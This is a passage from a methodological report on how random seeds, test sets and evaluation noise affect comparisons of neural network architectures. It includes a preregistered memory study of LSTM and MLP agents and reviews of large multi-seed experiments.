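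The runs varied so little that the main result is not in doubt. For digits at random positions, seen with one eye, BLT had an error of 24.5% and B-K 42.9%, with standard errors of 0.2 points or less. When two architectures perform similarly, it matters whether the test treats runs or images as the unit. On the clothes images, BT had an average error of 41.2%, and a new, deeper feedforward network called B-D averaged 40.8%. McNemar's test, which compares the networks image by image, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The published standard errors give a t of about 4 across runs, though it could be as low as 2 because of rounding. The two results are compatible because the t-test assesses whether the difference would hold for new training runs on the same images, while McNemar's test assesses whether it would hold for the same trained networks on new images.

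Adding B-D changed the conclusions more than extra seeds for the original six networks could have, because it showed that a deeper feedforward network could match a recurrent one. B-D has four layers and as many weights as BL. When the hidden digit was always in the centre of the image, B-D had a lower error than BLT (16.0% against 17.3%), while the other feedforward networks had much higher errors. Ernst and colleagues suggest that B-D learned which parts of a centred digit usually stay visible.

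Recent comparisons still differ in what they repeat. *Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025) averages over five seeds and describes the standard deviations as negligible. Its feedback network beat a feedforward one at every noise level, by 41.8% to 36.3% on clean photographs and by 27.8% to 26.0% at the strongest noise. Calhas and Oliveira call the feedback network more robust, but its score fell 14 points with noise while the feedforward network's fell 10, so it was less robust by the slope measure.

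*Seeing what is not there* (Salvatella, Farndale Wright and Clayton, 2026) uses McNemar's test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, as Spoerer and colleagues did. The study tested whether networks detect illusory shapes, whose outlines people see although they aren't drawn. The full network detected 27.8% of the shapes, a version without lateral connections 15.7%, and a version without top-down connections 3.3%. The published standard deviations, at most 1.2 points, come from five separate sets of 2,000 test images, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Keeping the pre-trained layers fixed during training raised the full network's figure to 61.8%, a bigger change than removing either kind of connection. Because detection is so sensitive to the training procedure, variation between seeds would be worth measuring too.

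Some researchers repeat training only for their main result. *SpikCTU* (2026), which presents a recurrent network for recognising spoken commands, reports five runs of the final design. On one set of spoken digits, the best seed reached 96.6% and the average was 95.5%. The experiments that vary individual parts of the network used one seed each, and the paper states that they are not significance tests.

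A comparison can also account for both sources of variation. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) counts a difference as established only if its interval across test cases excludes zero for every seed in a set chosen beforehand. Even if training luck alone made a third of single comparisons significant, five independent comparisons would all significantly favour the same network only about three times in 10,000. For its main results, the paper also combines five seeds in a model that estimates how much the difference varies between them. It warns that the combined interval is somewhat too narrow, because all five seeds share the same test cases and averaging over seeds cannot remove the luck in choosing those cases. Reveron-Fonseca separately estimates how much of the variation comes from the seed, the test environment and repeated evaluation of the same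 weights.

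## Thirty paired seeds for a claim about memory

Reveron-Fonseca's comparison of networks with and without memory began as a pilot with three seeds. The task came from XLand-MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings. One agent was an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, and the other was an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feedforward network that chooses each action from the current view alone. The LSTM succeeded more often with every seed, by 17 to 42 percentage points. A sign-flip test on three pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.25, but such a large gap in a task that hides information looked like a clear benefit of memory.

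Reveron-Fonseca then trained both networks with the same 30 seeds and tested the final weights on 64 maps. The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and the MLP in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points with a 95% interval from 20.8 to 29.5. The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one. The 30 seeds included the pilot's three, but the 27 new pairs are plenty to confirm the gap. Determining whether memory caused the gap required training other networks.

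### Four sources of variation

The agents choose their actions partly at random, so the same weights may solve a map once and fail on it the next time. To measure this, Reveron-Fonseca evaluated every finished run on the same 64 maps three more times with new random numbers. The average scores hardly changed, but the scores of individual runs did. Across seeds, scores from two evaluations of the same weights had a correlation of 0.81 for the LSTM and 0.70 for the MLP.

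These repeats make it possible to split the result of one episode (1 for success, 0 for failure) into parts:

result = overall mean + seed + map + seed-by-map + noise

The seed part is how much better or worse than average one trained network does across all maps. The map part is how easy a map is for all networks of that kind. The seed-by-map part covers trained networks that happen to be good or bad at particular maps. Noise is whatever changes when the same network plays the same map again. The approach comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed in the 1960s to separate the sources of error in tests and ratings.

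With S seeds, M maps and R evaluations of each run, the variance of the average score is

σ²(seed)/S + σ²(map)/M + σ²(seed-by-map)/(S × M) + σ²(noise)/(S × M × R)

More seeds reduce every term except the map term, more maps reduce every term except the seed term, and more evaluations reduce only the noise. For the MLP, one run evaluated once on 64 maps gives these values:

| Source | Variance per episode | Divided by | Variance of the run's score |
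|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 1 | 0.0032 |
| Seed-by-map | 0.0184 | 64 | 0.0003 |
| Noise | 0.1313 | 64 | 0.0021 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 64 | 0.0014 |

If all runs face the same maps, the map term shifts their scores equally and adds no variance between runs. The other three terms add up to a variance of 0.0055, which is a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Noise makes up 37% of that variance, compared with 16% for the LSTM.

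### From variances to numbers of seeds

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points between these two networks on the same 64 maps, with one evaluation per run. The variances now have to describe the difference between paired runs. Its noise variance is 0.2111 per episode, or 0.0033 over 64 maps, and this is about a quarter of the total. The published figures imply a total of about 0.0134, a standard deviation of 11.6 points. The usual sample-size formula loses its factor of two, because the variance of a difference already includes both networks:

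n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0134 / 0.10² = 10.5

The researcher therefore needs 11 pairs. Evaluating each run three times would cut the noise to 0.0011 and the total to 0.0112, which lowers the number only to nine. The same calculation for other gaps and measures gives the following numbers of paired seeds:

| Measure | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points, three evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
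| Final success | 3 | 11 | 43 | 36 |
| Average success during training | 2 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Task acquired, yes or no | 24 | 93 | 369 | 183 |

The smallest numbers of pairs are too low because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. If the differences are normally distributed, a t-test on three pairs would detect a 20-point gap in final success only about 39% of the time. The t-test needs five pairs to detect that gap 80% of the time, and the sign-flip test detects it 77% of the time with six. With 11 pairs, the t-test detects a 10-point gap about 73% of the time. With 43 pairs and a 5-point gap, the formula's error is negligible.

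These numbers do not transfer to other comparisons. Verma needed 16 seeds per version to detect a five-point difference with language models, while the formula gives 43 pairs here. Even on the same task, the LSTM's lead over a stronger MLP, described below, varied only about half as much between seeds, so detecting a five-point difference would take about 11 pairs.

A small pilot can also give a misleading estimate of the variance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports two tasks on which the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. With ten seeds, the intervals ranged from about 5% on its easiest tasks to 30% on its hardest.

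### The cost of a yes-or-no verdict

Researchers often use a run's learning curve to judge whether it acquired the task. To decide this, Reveron-Fonseca applied a fixed rule to each run's success on 32 validation maps during training. By this rule, 26 of the 30 LSTM runs acquired the task and none of the MLP runs did.

A yes-or-no result with probability p of "yes" has variance p(1 − p). When p is 26/30, the variance is 0.116, more than eight times that of the gap in final success. The number of seeds needed rises in proportion to the variance.

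The variance model attributes 76% of that variation in verdicts to evaluation noise, and the interval for real differences between seeds includes zero. For a run close to the cut-off, a few lucky or unlucky validation episodes decide the verdict. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved checkpoints with three new sets of random numbers, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Repeated evaluation therefore helps much more here than it does for final success. With three evaluations per run, detecting a 10-point difference takes 46 seeds instead of 93.

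The abstract says that the verdict would need about a hundred seeds "for the same gap", but this treats ten points of final success and ten points in the share of runs above a cut-off as the same quantity. Suppose final success has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, as it did for the LSTM, and 87% of runs exceed the cut-off. If a second network had the same spread but averaged 10 points lower, only 48% of its runs would exceed the cut-off, a drop of about 38 points. With independent runs, detecting the difference between the networks would take about 12 seeds per network from the scores and about 20 from the verdicts, so the verdict is still the worse measure, but by less than a factor of two.

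Medical researchers face the same problem when they sort patients into normal and abnormal. *Reporting Recommendations for Tumor Marker Prognostic Studies (REMARK)* notes that splitting a measurement into two categories loses more information than splitting it into several, and that results can change with the cut-off. Yet a share of patients, or of runs, is often easier to interpret than an average. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* describes a compromise that calculates the share beyond the cut-off from the mean and standard deviation of the original measurements. This keeps the precision of those measurements but requires knowing the shape of their distribution, which researchers cannot determine from a handful of runs.

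### When more maps help and more seeds do not

The numbers of seeds in the table apply to the 64 test maps that both networks played. For a claim about new maps, the uncertainty also includes the map term, σ²(map)/M, which does not shrink with more seeds. For the MLP's success rate, this term is 0.0911/64 = 0.0014, which alone gives a 95% interval of ±7.4 points. An interval of ±5 points would require more than 140 maps, however many seeds are used.

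The gap between the networks varies less from map to map than their scores do, because a hard map tends to lower both scores. Estimating the gap to within ±5 points requires 21 seeds for a claim about the fixed maps and 178 for a claim about new maps. Those figures imply that variation between maps alone contributes ±4.7 points, so the extra seeds are needed to make the uncertainty from seeds small enough to keep the total within ±5. Doubling the number of maps to 128 would reduce the requirement from 178 seeds to fewer than 40.

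*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction for language models. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly in the first but not the second.

The best use of extra computation depends on which source of variance is largest. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied a similar model to a safety benchmark on which three language models judged the answers. The choice of judge contributed 44% of the variance of the average score, while randomness between repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%. On a multiple-choice benchmark, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that used the same number of calls mainly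 for new questions.

### What else differed between the networks

The LSTM had 11,367 weights and the MLP 2,919, so the gap could have come from size. It could also have come from the LSTM's ability to track time. Each episode lasted at most 32 steps, and success at step t earned a reward of 1 − 0.9t/32, so later success earned less. An LSTM can count steps in its memory, but an MLP given the same view early and late in an episode produces the same output both times.

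This matters during training because the agent learns partly by comparing the reward it gets with the reward it expected. If it doesn't know the time, it has to expect an average of the early and late values, which is wrong in both cases. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues had described this problem years earlier in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In their example, an agent can stay where it is and score nothing, or jump and gain one point, but after jumping it loses a point at every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that doesn't know the time can do no better than never jumping. They also found that adding the remaining time to the input improved performance on many simulated movement tasks, and suggested that recurrent networks might partly compensate when it is left out.

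Reveron-Fonseca trained new networks to separate the effects of size, memory and time. In this table, "clock" means the network received the time step as an extra input.

| Network | Weights | Seeds | Success on new maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11,367 | 20 | 95.0 |
| LSTM with memory erased at every step | 11,367 | 20 | 67.0 |
| The same, with a clock | 11,495 | 10 | 91.5 |
| Small MLP | 2,919 | 10 | 61.9 |
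| Small MLP with a clock | 2,951 | 10 | 90.7 |
| Wide MLP | 11,401 | 10 | 65.1 |
| Wide MLP with a clock | 11,399 | 20 | 91.7 |
| MLP with the last four views and a clock | 11,381 | 10 | 74.2 |

These scores are not directly comparable with those of the first 30 seeds, because they come from each run's best checkpoint on the validation maps instead of its final weights.

### Preregistration and sealed maps

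Before any of these runs, Reveron-Fonseca wrote down three main contrasts. The first two predicted that the LSTM would beat the wide MLP with a clock and the LSTM with erased memory, each by at least 15 points. The third used a version of the task in which the agent sees everything. Reveron-Fonseca never ran it but still counted it in the Holm correction, which made the correction slightly stricter for the first contrast. To count as supported, a contrast needed an adjusted sign-flip p-value below 0.05, an interval above zero and an average at or above its threshold.

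The test used 64 new maps, chosen without running any network on them. Reveron-Fonseca committed the analysis code before opening the maps, and opened them only once. The software prevents anyone from opening them again with a different analysis.

| Contrast | Difference in points (95% interval) | p | Adjusted p | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM − wide MLP with a clock | 3.3 (0.9 to 6.0) | 0.021 | 0.041 | no |
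| LSTM − LSTM with erased memory | 28.0 (25.3 to 29.9) | 0.000002 | 0.000006 | yes |
| LSTM + wide MLP with a clock − 2 × four-view MLP | 39.2 (32.5 to 47.9) | 0.002 | 0.010 | yes |

The last row is a secondary contrast, corrected for multiple comparisons within a family of five. It sums the four-view network's shortfalls against two other networks, so the average shortfall is half the value shown, or 19.6 points.

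The difference in the first row is statistically significant, and without a threshold set in advance, a paper could have reported it as confirmation that memory helps. Because the interval ends at 6.0 points, the data also contradict an advantage of 15 points, which is a stronger finding than failing to detect one.

That interval covers variation between seeds but not the choice of maps. If the map term were as large as it was for the first pair of networks, the interval would widen to roughly −2 to 9 points. The map term is probably smaller here, because both networks solve most maps. The remaining 3.3-point lead is therefore less certain to hold on other maps than the p-value suggests, but a 15-point advantage is still implausible.

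The test on the sealed maps also reused training runs that had already been tested on an earlier set of maps, so the 20 seeds were not a fresh sample. Before freezing the final analysis, Reveron-Fonseca had seen the earlier results, in which the LSTM led the wide MLP with a clock by 4.9 points. The thresholds were set before all of these results, which left little room to adjust the conclusion.

The design was not publicly registered either. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) explains that public, time-stamped plans let readers check whether a finding presented as a test was actually discovered in the data. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of how networks represent fluids, labels every result as confirmatory,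 exploratory or post hoc. In two of its three studies, the researchers also recorded a digital fingerprint of every trained network before opening the test data, so that nobody could swap a network unnoticed afterwards.

### Mostly a clock

Reveron-Fonseca added several networks after seeing some of the results, and reports their contrasts as exploratory, without correction. Each rests on ten paired seeds.

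| Change | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Clock added to the wide MLP | 26.6 (21.5 to 30.5) |
| Clock added to the small MLP | 28.8 (24.0 to 31.6) |
| Clock added to the LSTM with erased memory | 24.1 (21.6 to 27.0) |
| Width added without a clock | 3.2 (−0.4 to 5.8) |
| Width added with a clock | 1.0 (−2.7 to 5.1) |
| From the small MLP with a clock to the LSTM | 5.3 (2.6 to 8.6) |
| From the LSTM with erased memory and a clock to the LSTM | 4.5 (2.5 to 6.9) |

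On these seeds, the LSTM beat the small MLP by 34.1 points. Reveron-Fonseca attributes 9% of this to width, 78% to the clock and 13% to whatever else the LSTM does. These shares depend on whether width or the clock is added first. Adding the clock first gives it 84% and width 3%, but the difference is not important.

The LSTM keeps track of time. A simple linear formula applied to its internal state explained 84% of the variation in the time step (R² = 0.84). An untrained LSTM already reached an R² of 0.52, because its state drifts as it takes in new views. Such a formula cannot show that the network uses the information. There is better evidence from erasing the LSTM's memory, which lowered its performance by 28 points. Giving the time to the LSTM without memory restored 24 of those points.

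The experiment with erased memory would have been misleading by itself. Erasing the memory caused a large loss on all 20 seeds, with the lowest p-value that 20 pairs allow. That result alone would have made a researcher more confident that the LSTM won by remembering what it had seen. Counting steps is also a use of memory, and the result shows that the LSTM depends on its recurrent state. But a designer can supply the time as one extra input, which adds 32 weights to the small MLP. No such simple substitute exists for remembering a part of the map that is now out of sight.

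The gap found in the pilot was therefore real, but the explanation for it was mostly wrong. More seeds could not have exposed the mistake, because the two networks would still have differed in size, memory and access to the time. Three thousand pairs would only have narrowed the interval around the 25-point gap to less than half a point on either side.

### Other comparisons of memory

A similar confound appears in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which ran 30 seeds on simulated movement tasks that hide either positions or speeds. Recurrent networks with this partial information often beat memory-free networks with full information. Recovering the hidden information cannot explain this advantage, because the memory-free networks already had it.

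A confound can also conceal a benefit of memory. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built pairs of games that are identical except that one version hides information. Two recurrent architectures scored almost the same on the versions with hidden information, 0.469 and 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. But hiding information lowered the first one's score by 0.090 less than the second's. The first had no overall lead only because it did worse when everything was visible. All seven memory architectures tended to do worse than a memory-free network on the fully visible versions.

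Reveron-Fonseca planned a contrast of this paired kind but did not run it. If the clock explanation is right, the LSTM would have beaten the small MLP even with the whole map in view, unless the agents could also see the time. That win would have shown that something besides the hidden surroundings contributed to the LSTM's advantage, but not what it was.

These results come from one author, one task, one training algorithm and small networks on a 7 × 7 grid. The benefit of a clock probably depends on how quickly episodes end and how steeply the reward falls, but Reveron-Fonseca did not test a reward that ignores time. If the explanation is right, the wide MLP without a clock should come close to the LSTM when the reward ignores time and training does not treat the 32-step limit as the end of the task. The code and all trained networks are public, so other researchers can run that test.

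## Repeating one training hundreds or thousands of times

Most researchers don't have the compute to train each network with even thirty seeds. A few have repeated one training hundreds or thousands of times, changing only the random choices. These repetitions show how large a difference chance alone can produce and where that difference comes from, though not which architecture is better.

### Ten thousand seeds

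Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds at 30 seconds per run, and with another 500 seeds at a minute per run. Training from scratch on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, would have taken too much computation, so Picard fine-tuned three networks that others had already trained, using 50 seeds for each. The last column below gives the expected gap between the best and worst scores if scores were normally distributed.

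| Training | Seeds | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Best minus worst | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 1.82 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, long | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, self-supervised | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

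Picard was looking for "black swans", seeds with radically different results, and counts the gap of 1.82 points between the best and worst seeds as a sign that they exist, since many published improvements are smaller. But this gap depends heavily on how many seeds one tries. For normally distributed scores, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs, 4.5 with fifty and 7.7 with ten thousand. Every gap in the table is close to the average for its number of runs, so the extreme seeds are about as far apart as one would expect from a normal distribution.

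The standard deviation is the more useful figure for comparing two single runs. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, two runs of the short training differ by 0.26 points on average, and by more than 0.64 points one time in twenty. Picard says the ImageNet figures are probably too low for networks trained from scratch, because all 50 runs started from the same weights in every layer except the last.

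### Data, weights and tuning

Changing the seed changes several sources of randomness at once. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues studied these sources separately on five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in images, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. To vary the data, they drew a new training set at random, with replacement, from all available examples and tested on the examples not drawn.

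The choice of data caused the most variation. Initial weights usually caused less than half as much variance as the data did, and about as much as the order of the training examples. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the search for hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They ran three automatic search methods 20 times each, with up to 200 trials per search. The searches produced different values, which caused about as much variance, on average, as the initial weights did. These variances overlap and do not add up to the total. The same is true of the language-model runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025).

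Most of the variation from data seems to come from the limited number of test examples. If a network is independently right with probability p on each of n examples, its accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.29 percentage points for 91% accuracy on 10,000 images, and 2.8 points for 66% accuracy on the 277 test examples of the smallest language task. The spreads that Bouthillier and colleagues measured were close to the values from this formula.

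### The case for randomising everything

Holding the data split and the hyperparameters fixed makes scores scatter less, so an average over such runs looks more precise. Bouthillier and colleagues argue that it is less precise. Whatever luck the fixed choices bring affects every run in the same way, so averaging cannot remove it. If V is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the correlation between runs that share the fixed choices, the average of k runs has variance

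V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.6V for five runs and 0.505V for a hundred. It never falls below 0.5V, the value for two independent runs.

In the experiments, a hundred runs that differed only in their initial weights estimated performance no more precisely than two runs in which everything was redone, including the hyperparameter search. A hundred runs with different data splits were equivalent to between two and ten such runs. Randomising everything except the hyperparameter search raised the equivalent to as many as 100 runs on some tasks, but left it at two on others. This approach took 21 hours of computation, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the search every time. The recommendation is therefore to randomise as many sources of variation as possible, many of which require no extra computation.

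The formula describes the average score of one network, but a comparison depends on the difference between two networks' scores. A hard test set lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels when both networks use the same split. Luck that favours one network, such as a split that happens to suit it or a hyperparameter search that happens to go well, does not cancel. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend drawing a new split for each pair of runs and using it for both networks. However, the scores can then no longer be compared with published results on the official test set.

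### The probability of winning a single run

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding whether algorithm A is better than algorithm B. The researcher trains both on matching splits, counts the share of pairs that A wins, and calculates a 95% bootstrap interval for that share. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on their five tasks. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a share of 0.75 means that the mean scores are 0.95 standard deviations apart.

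Suppose architecture A wins 21 of the recommended 29 pairs of runs, a share of 0.72. Resampling the 29 outcomes with replacement gives an interval from 16/29 to 25/29, or 0.55 to 0.86. The whole interval is above 0.5, so A counts as better. A needs at least 20 wins for this result, because with 19 the interval would start at 14/29, or 0.48, and the comparison would be inconclusive.

The condition on the upper end of the interval only screens out improvements that would be small even at that end. Meeting it does not establish that the true probability reaches 0.75, and in this example the probability could be as low as 0.55. If A won 600 of 1,000 pairs, the interval would run from 0.57 to 0.63, and the improvement would count as significant but not meaningful.

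The figure of 29 is also too low. It comes from a formula meant to give a 95% chance of detection with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins in 29 matched pairs uses less information. If A's true probability of winning is 0.75, it wins at least 20 of the 29 pairs about 83% of the time.

The rule is unreliable with only a handful of runs. In the invented example at the start of this report, the proposed network beat the baseline on all five seeds. Every resample therefore contains five wins, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 and the proposed network passes, although a sign test on the same five wins gives p = 0.0625.

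In simulations with 50 runs per algorithm, the rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and gave false positives about 5% of the time. Comparing the difference in averages with a fixed threshold missed about 90% of meaningful improvements. This result is not evidence against the t-test, because the fixed threshold was two standard deviations regardless of the number of runs, while the difference a t-test requires shrinks as runs are added. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge this distinction.

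### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Picard inferred that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread stopped shrinking once accuracy had levelled off. Jordan tested this with 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths. At the longest, 64 passes through CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Some seeds scored above 95%, making over a tenth fewer errors than average. But in the split-half test described earlier, even the network that did best on one half of the images was no better than average on the other.

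Jordan attributes this variation to the independence of errors discussed with McNemar's test, which makes each run's classification of a borderline image close to a coin toss. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these successes are unrelated, both images should be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, and they were in 21.83%. A standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points is 15 images out of 10,000, which is also the standard deviation of the number of heads in 900 fair coin tosses.

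Jordan estimated how much the runs differ in real quality by subtracting the variance that independent errors would cause from the observed variance. About a twentieth of the variance remained, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.033 points. This is the expected spread in accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images of the same kind. Most of the observed variance is therefore noise from the finite test set, which longer training does not remove. This explains Picard's observation without assuming that some seeds are intrinsically good.

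Some disagreement between runs is unavoidable if the networks, taken together, are well calibrated. In a two-class task, calibration means that among the images that a share q of runs assign to the first class, a share q really belong to it. The average error rate on these images is then q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), while the variance between runs on each image is q(1 − q), half the error rate. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of accuracy on n images is therefore the error rate divided by 2n. For a 5% error rate on 2,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.35 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks and found that it predicted the spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so in this setting one trained network is enough to estimate how much retraining would change the score.

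### What independent errors mean for comparing architectures

Extra seeds are still useful for comparing architectures on one fixed test set, even though Jordan found that all fully trained runs are about equally good. A single score is uncertain by 0.15 points, whatever the cause, and the difference between two single scores by 0.21. If a new architecture is on average 0.2 points better on these images, it will score lower in about one in six comparisons of one run each. With five runs each, its average will be lower about one time in 60.

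Running more seeds does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of test images, just as it does not reduce the map term in Reveron-Fonseca's variance model. One run's score of 94.42% on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.23 points as an estimate of accuracy on new images. Averaging over runs removes the part caused by random variation between runs, but about 0.18 points would remain even after 60,000 runs, because some test sets are harder than others.

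If errors on different examples are independent, the variance in accuracy between runs cannot exceed p(1 − p)/n, where p is the mean accuracy and n is the number of test examples. A larger spread means that some runs are better than others, or at least that errors on different examples are correlated. Picard's standard deviation of 0.23 points is below the limit of 0.30, so it gives no sign of real differences in quality. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, retraining moved the score by about twice the sampling error, which independent errors cannot explain. A researcher with a handful of runs can make this comparison too, but a standard deviation from five runs is so imprecise that only a large excess over the limit would be informative.

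### Where a lucky seed really is better

Jordan also measured the two exceptions, unstable training and test data from a different source than the training data. To study instability, Jordan fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a task with pairs of sentences. The standard deviation on the test set was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The estimated standard deviations in real quality were 0.21 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation in the larger model reflected real differences between runs.

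Instability can be hard to see in the scores. On CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0 increased their standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in the networks' real quality rose fivefold. A new architecture trained at the baseline's learning rate could be similarly unstable without its scores varying much more.

Runs also differed more in real quality on test data from a different source. Across 1,000 ImageNet runs, the standard deviation in real quality was at most 0.07 points on ordinary test images, and the variance was at least six times as large on three shifted test sets.

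Measures other than accuracy can behave differently. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of inputs for which a program can prove that small changes will not alter the network's answer. Across only ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best and worst seeds. Seeds that did well also tended to do well on new test data, with correlations of 96.3% and 45.5%, compared with 3.1% for Jordan's accuracies.

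Medical imaging often involves shifted test data, because a system trained on scans from one hospital has to work at another. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained published systems for detecting prostate cancer, pancreatic cancer and malignant lung nodules seven to ten times each. Although every system combined the outputs of 5 or 20 networks, the chance of ranking a diseased case above a healthy one still differed by 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points between the best and worst training.

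Bosma and colleagues then compared retrainings of the same system with a paired bootstrap over patients, a common method in the field that ignores variation between trainings. Of 174 comparisons, 26 gave p below 0.05, which is 15% instead of the expected 5%. At a threshold of 0.001, significant results occurred at 17 times the expected rate.

The 174 comparisons count every pair of retrainings twice, once in each direction, so 30% of the 87 pairs had a "significant" winner, compared with an expected 10%. Bosma and colleagues give a 95% interval of 9.6% to 20.2% for the 15% rate among the 174 comparisons. The true uncertainty is larger, because their interval treats the comparisons as independent even though they come from only 24 retrained systems. The excess is to be expected from Jordan's results on shifted test data, since the test scans came from outside institutions.

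A permutation test that shuffles whole training runs gave p below 0.05 in 4.7% of 30,000 simulated comparisons between two sets of ten runs. Bosma and colleagues also estimated that if every entry in a prostate-cancer competition were retrained, the winner would come first again only 38% of the time, assuming that every entry varied as much between trainings as their own system.

### Choosing the best seed

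Some researchers train a network several times and report only the best run. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) calculated in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* that, for normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. With Picard's short training, choosing the best of ten seeds by their test scores would add about 0.35 points to the reported accuracy. If the baseline was run only once, this gain could be mistaken for the effect of a better architecture.

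Choosing the best run on separate validation data is more honest than choosing it on the test data, but it raises the expected test score much less. The expected gain is the gain from choosing on the test data multiplied by the correlation between validation and test scores. Bajgar and colleagues measured correlations of 0.10 over 74 runs of an image classifier and 0.18 over 370 runs of a reading-comprehension network. With a correlation of 0.10, the expected gain from choosing the best of ten seeds would be less than 0.04 points.

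They propose fixing n and reporting the expected result of the best of n runs, estimated from more than n runs, so that a team with more computers gains no advantage. This makes sense for a product whose developers will train several networks and keep one. In stable trainings like Jordan's, though, keeping the best network gives almost no improvement.

Selection can also happen unintentionally. A researcher who repeatedly adjusts a network and keeps whatever scores better is also trying new random numbers each time, even if none of the adjustments matters. Picard suspects that this, together with reviewers' preference for high scores, has led to many overstated results in computer vision, but the experiments could not measure how often such selection happens.

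### Repeating the evaluation but not the training

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the evaluation of a network rather than its training. The benchmarks were for sparse autoencoders, networks that split the internal activity of a language model into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on one trained autoencoder, with a different seed each time. The network never changed, so all the variation came from the evaluation, for example from training the small classifiers that some of the benchmarks use.

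The standard deviation ranged from 0.1% to 39% of the average score, and was below 7% for most of the benchmarks' headline scores. These percentages exaggerate differences in noise when average scores are close to zero. Two settings of one benchmark both had a standard deviation of 0.010, but this was 39% of the average score in one setting (0.025) and 2.8% in the other (0.345). Chanin therefore also gives the smallest difference between two single scores that can be trusted, which is 3.93 times the standard deviation. This difference was 0.008 for one of the most repeatable benchmarks and 0.086 for one of the noisiest.

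Passing that threshold shows only that two trained autoencoders differ. To find out whether one design is better than another, Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. For one metric that was repeatable to within 0.2%, the training seed accounted for 26% of the variance and the choice of variant for 25%. For another, the seed accounted for 71% and the variant for 5%. Only 7 of 34 metrics differed between variants by clearly more than chance would produce.

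On nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds had a different winner. That is fewer than the roughly 13 metrics (37.5%) expected if winners were drawn at random from four variants, so Chanin treats the count as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

### What a handful of seeds leaves fixed

A study with few seeds per network can still measure the variation between seeds fairly well if it includes many networks. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports results for 16 versions of a small language model, one trained five times and the other 15 twice each. Pooling the variances within versions gives a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats with 19 degrees of freedom, so the true value is probably between 0.8 and 1.5 times the estimate, a much narrower range than five runs of a single version would give. Pooling assumes that all versions vary equally between seeds, and two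 runs per version are too few to confirm this.

Even a precise estimate of this kind covers only the variation that the seed controls, because the training and test sets stay the same. In the experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues, the choice of data affected the results more than any single factor that the seed changes.

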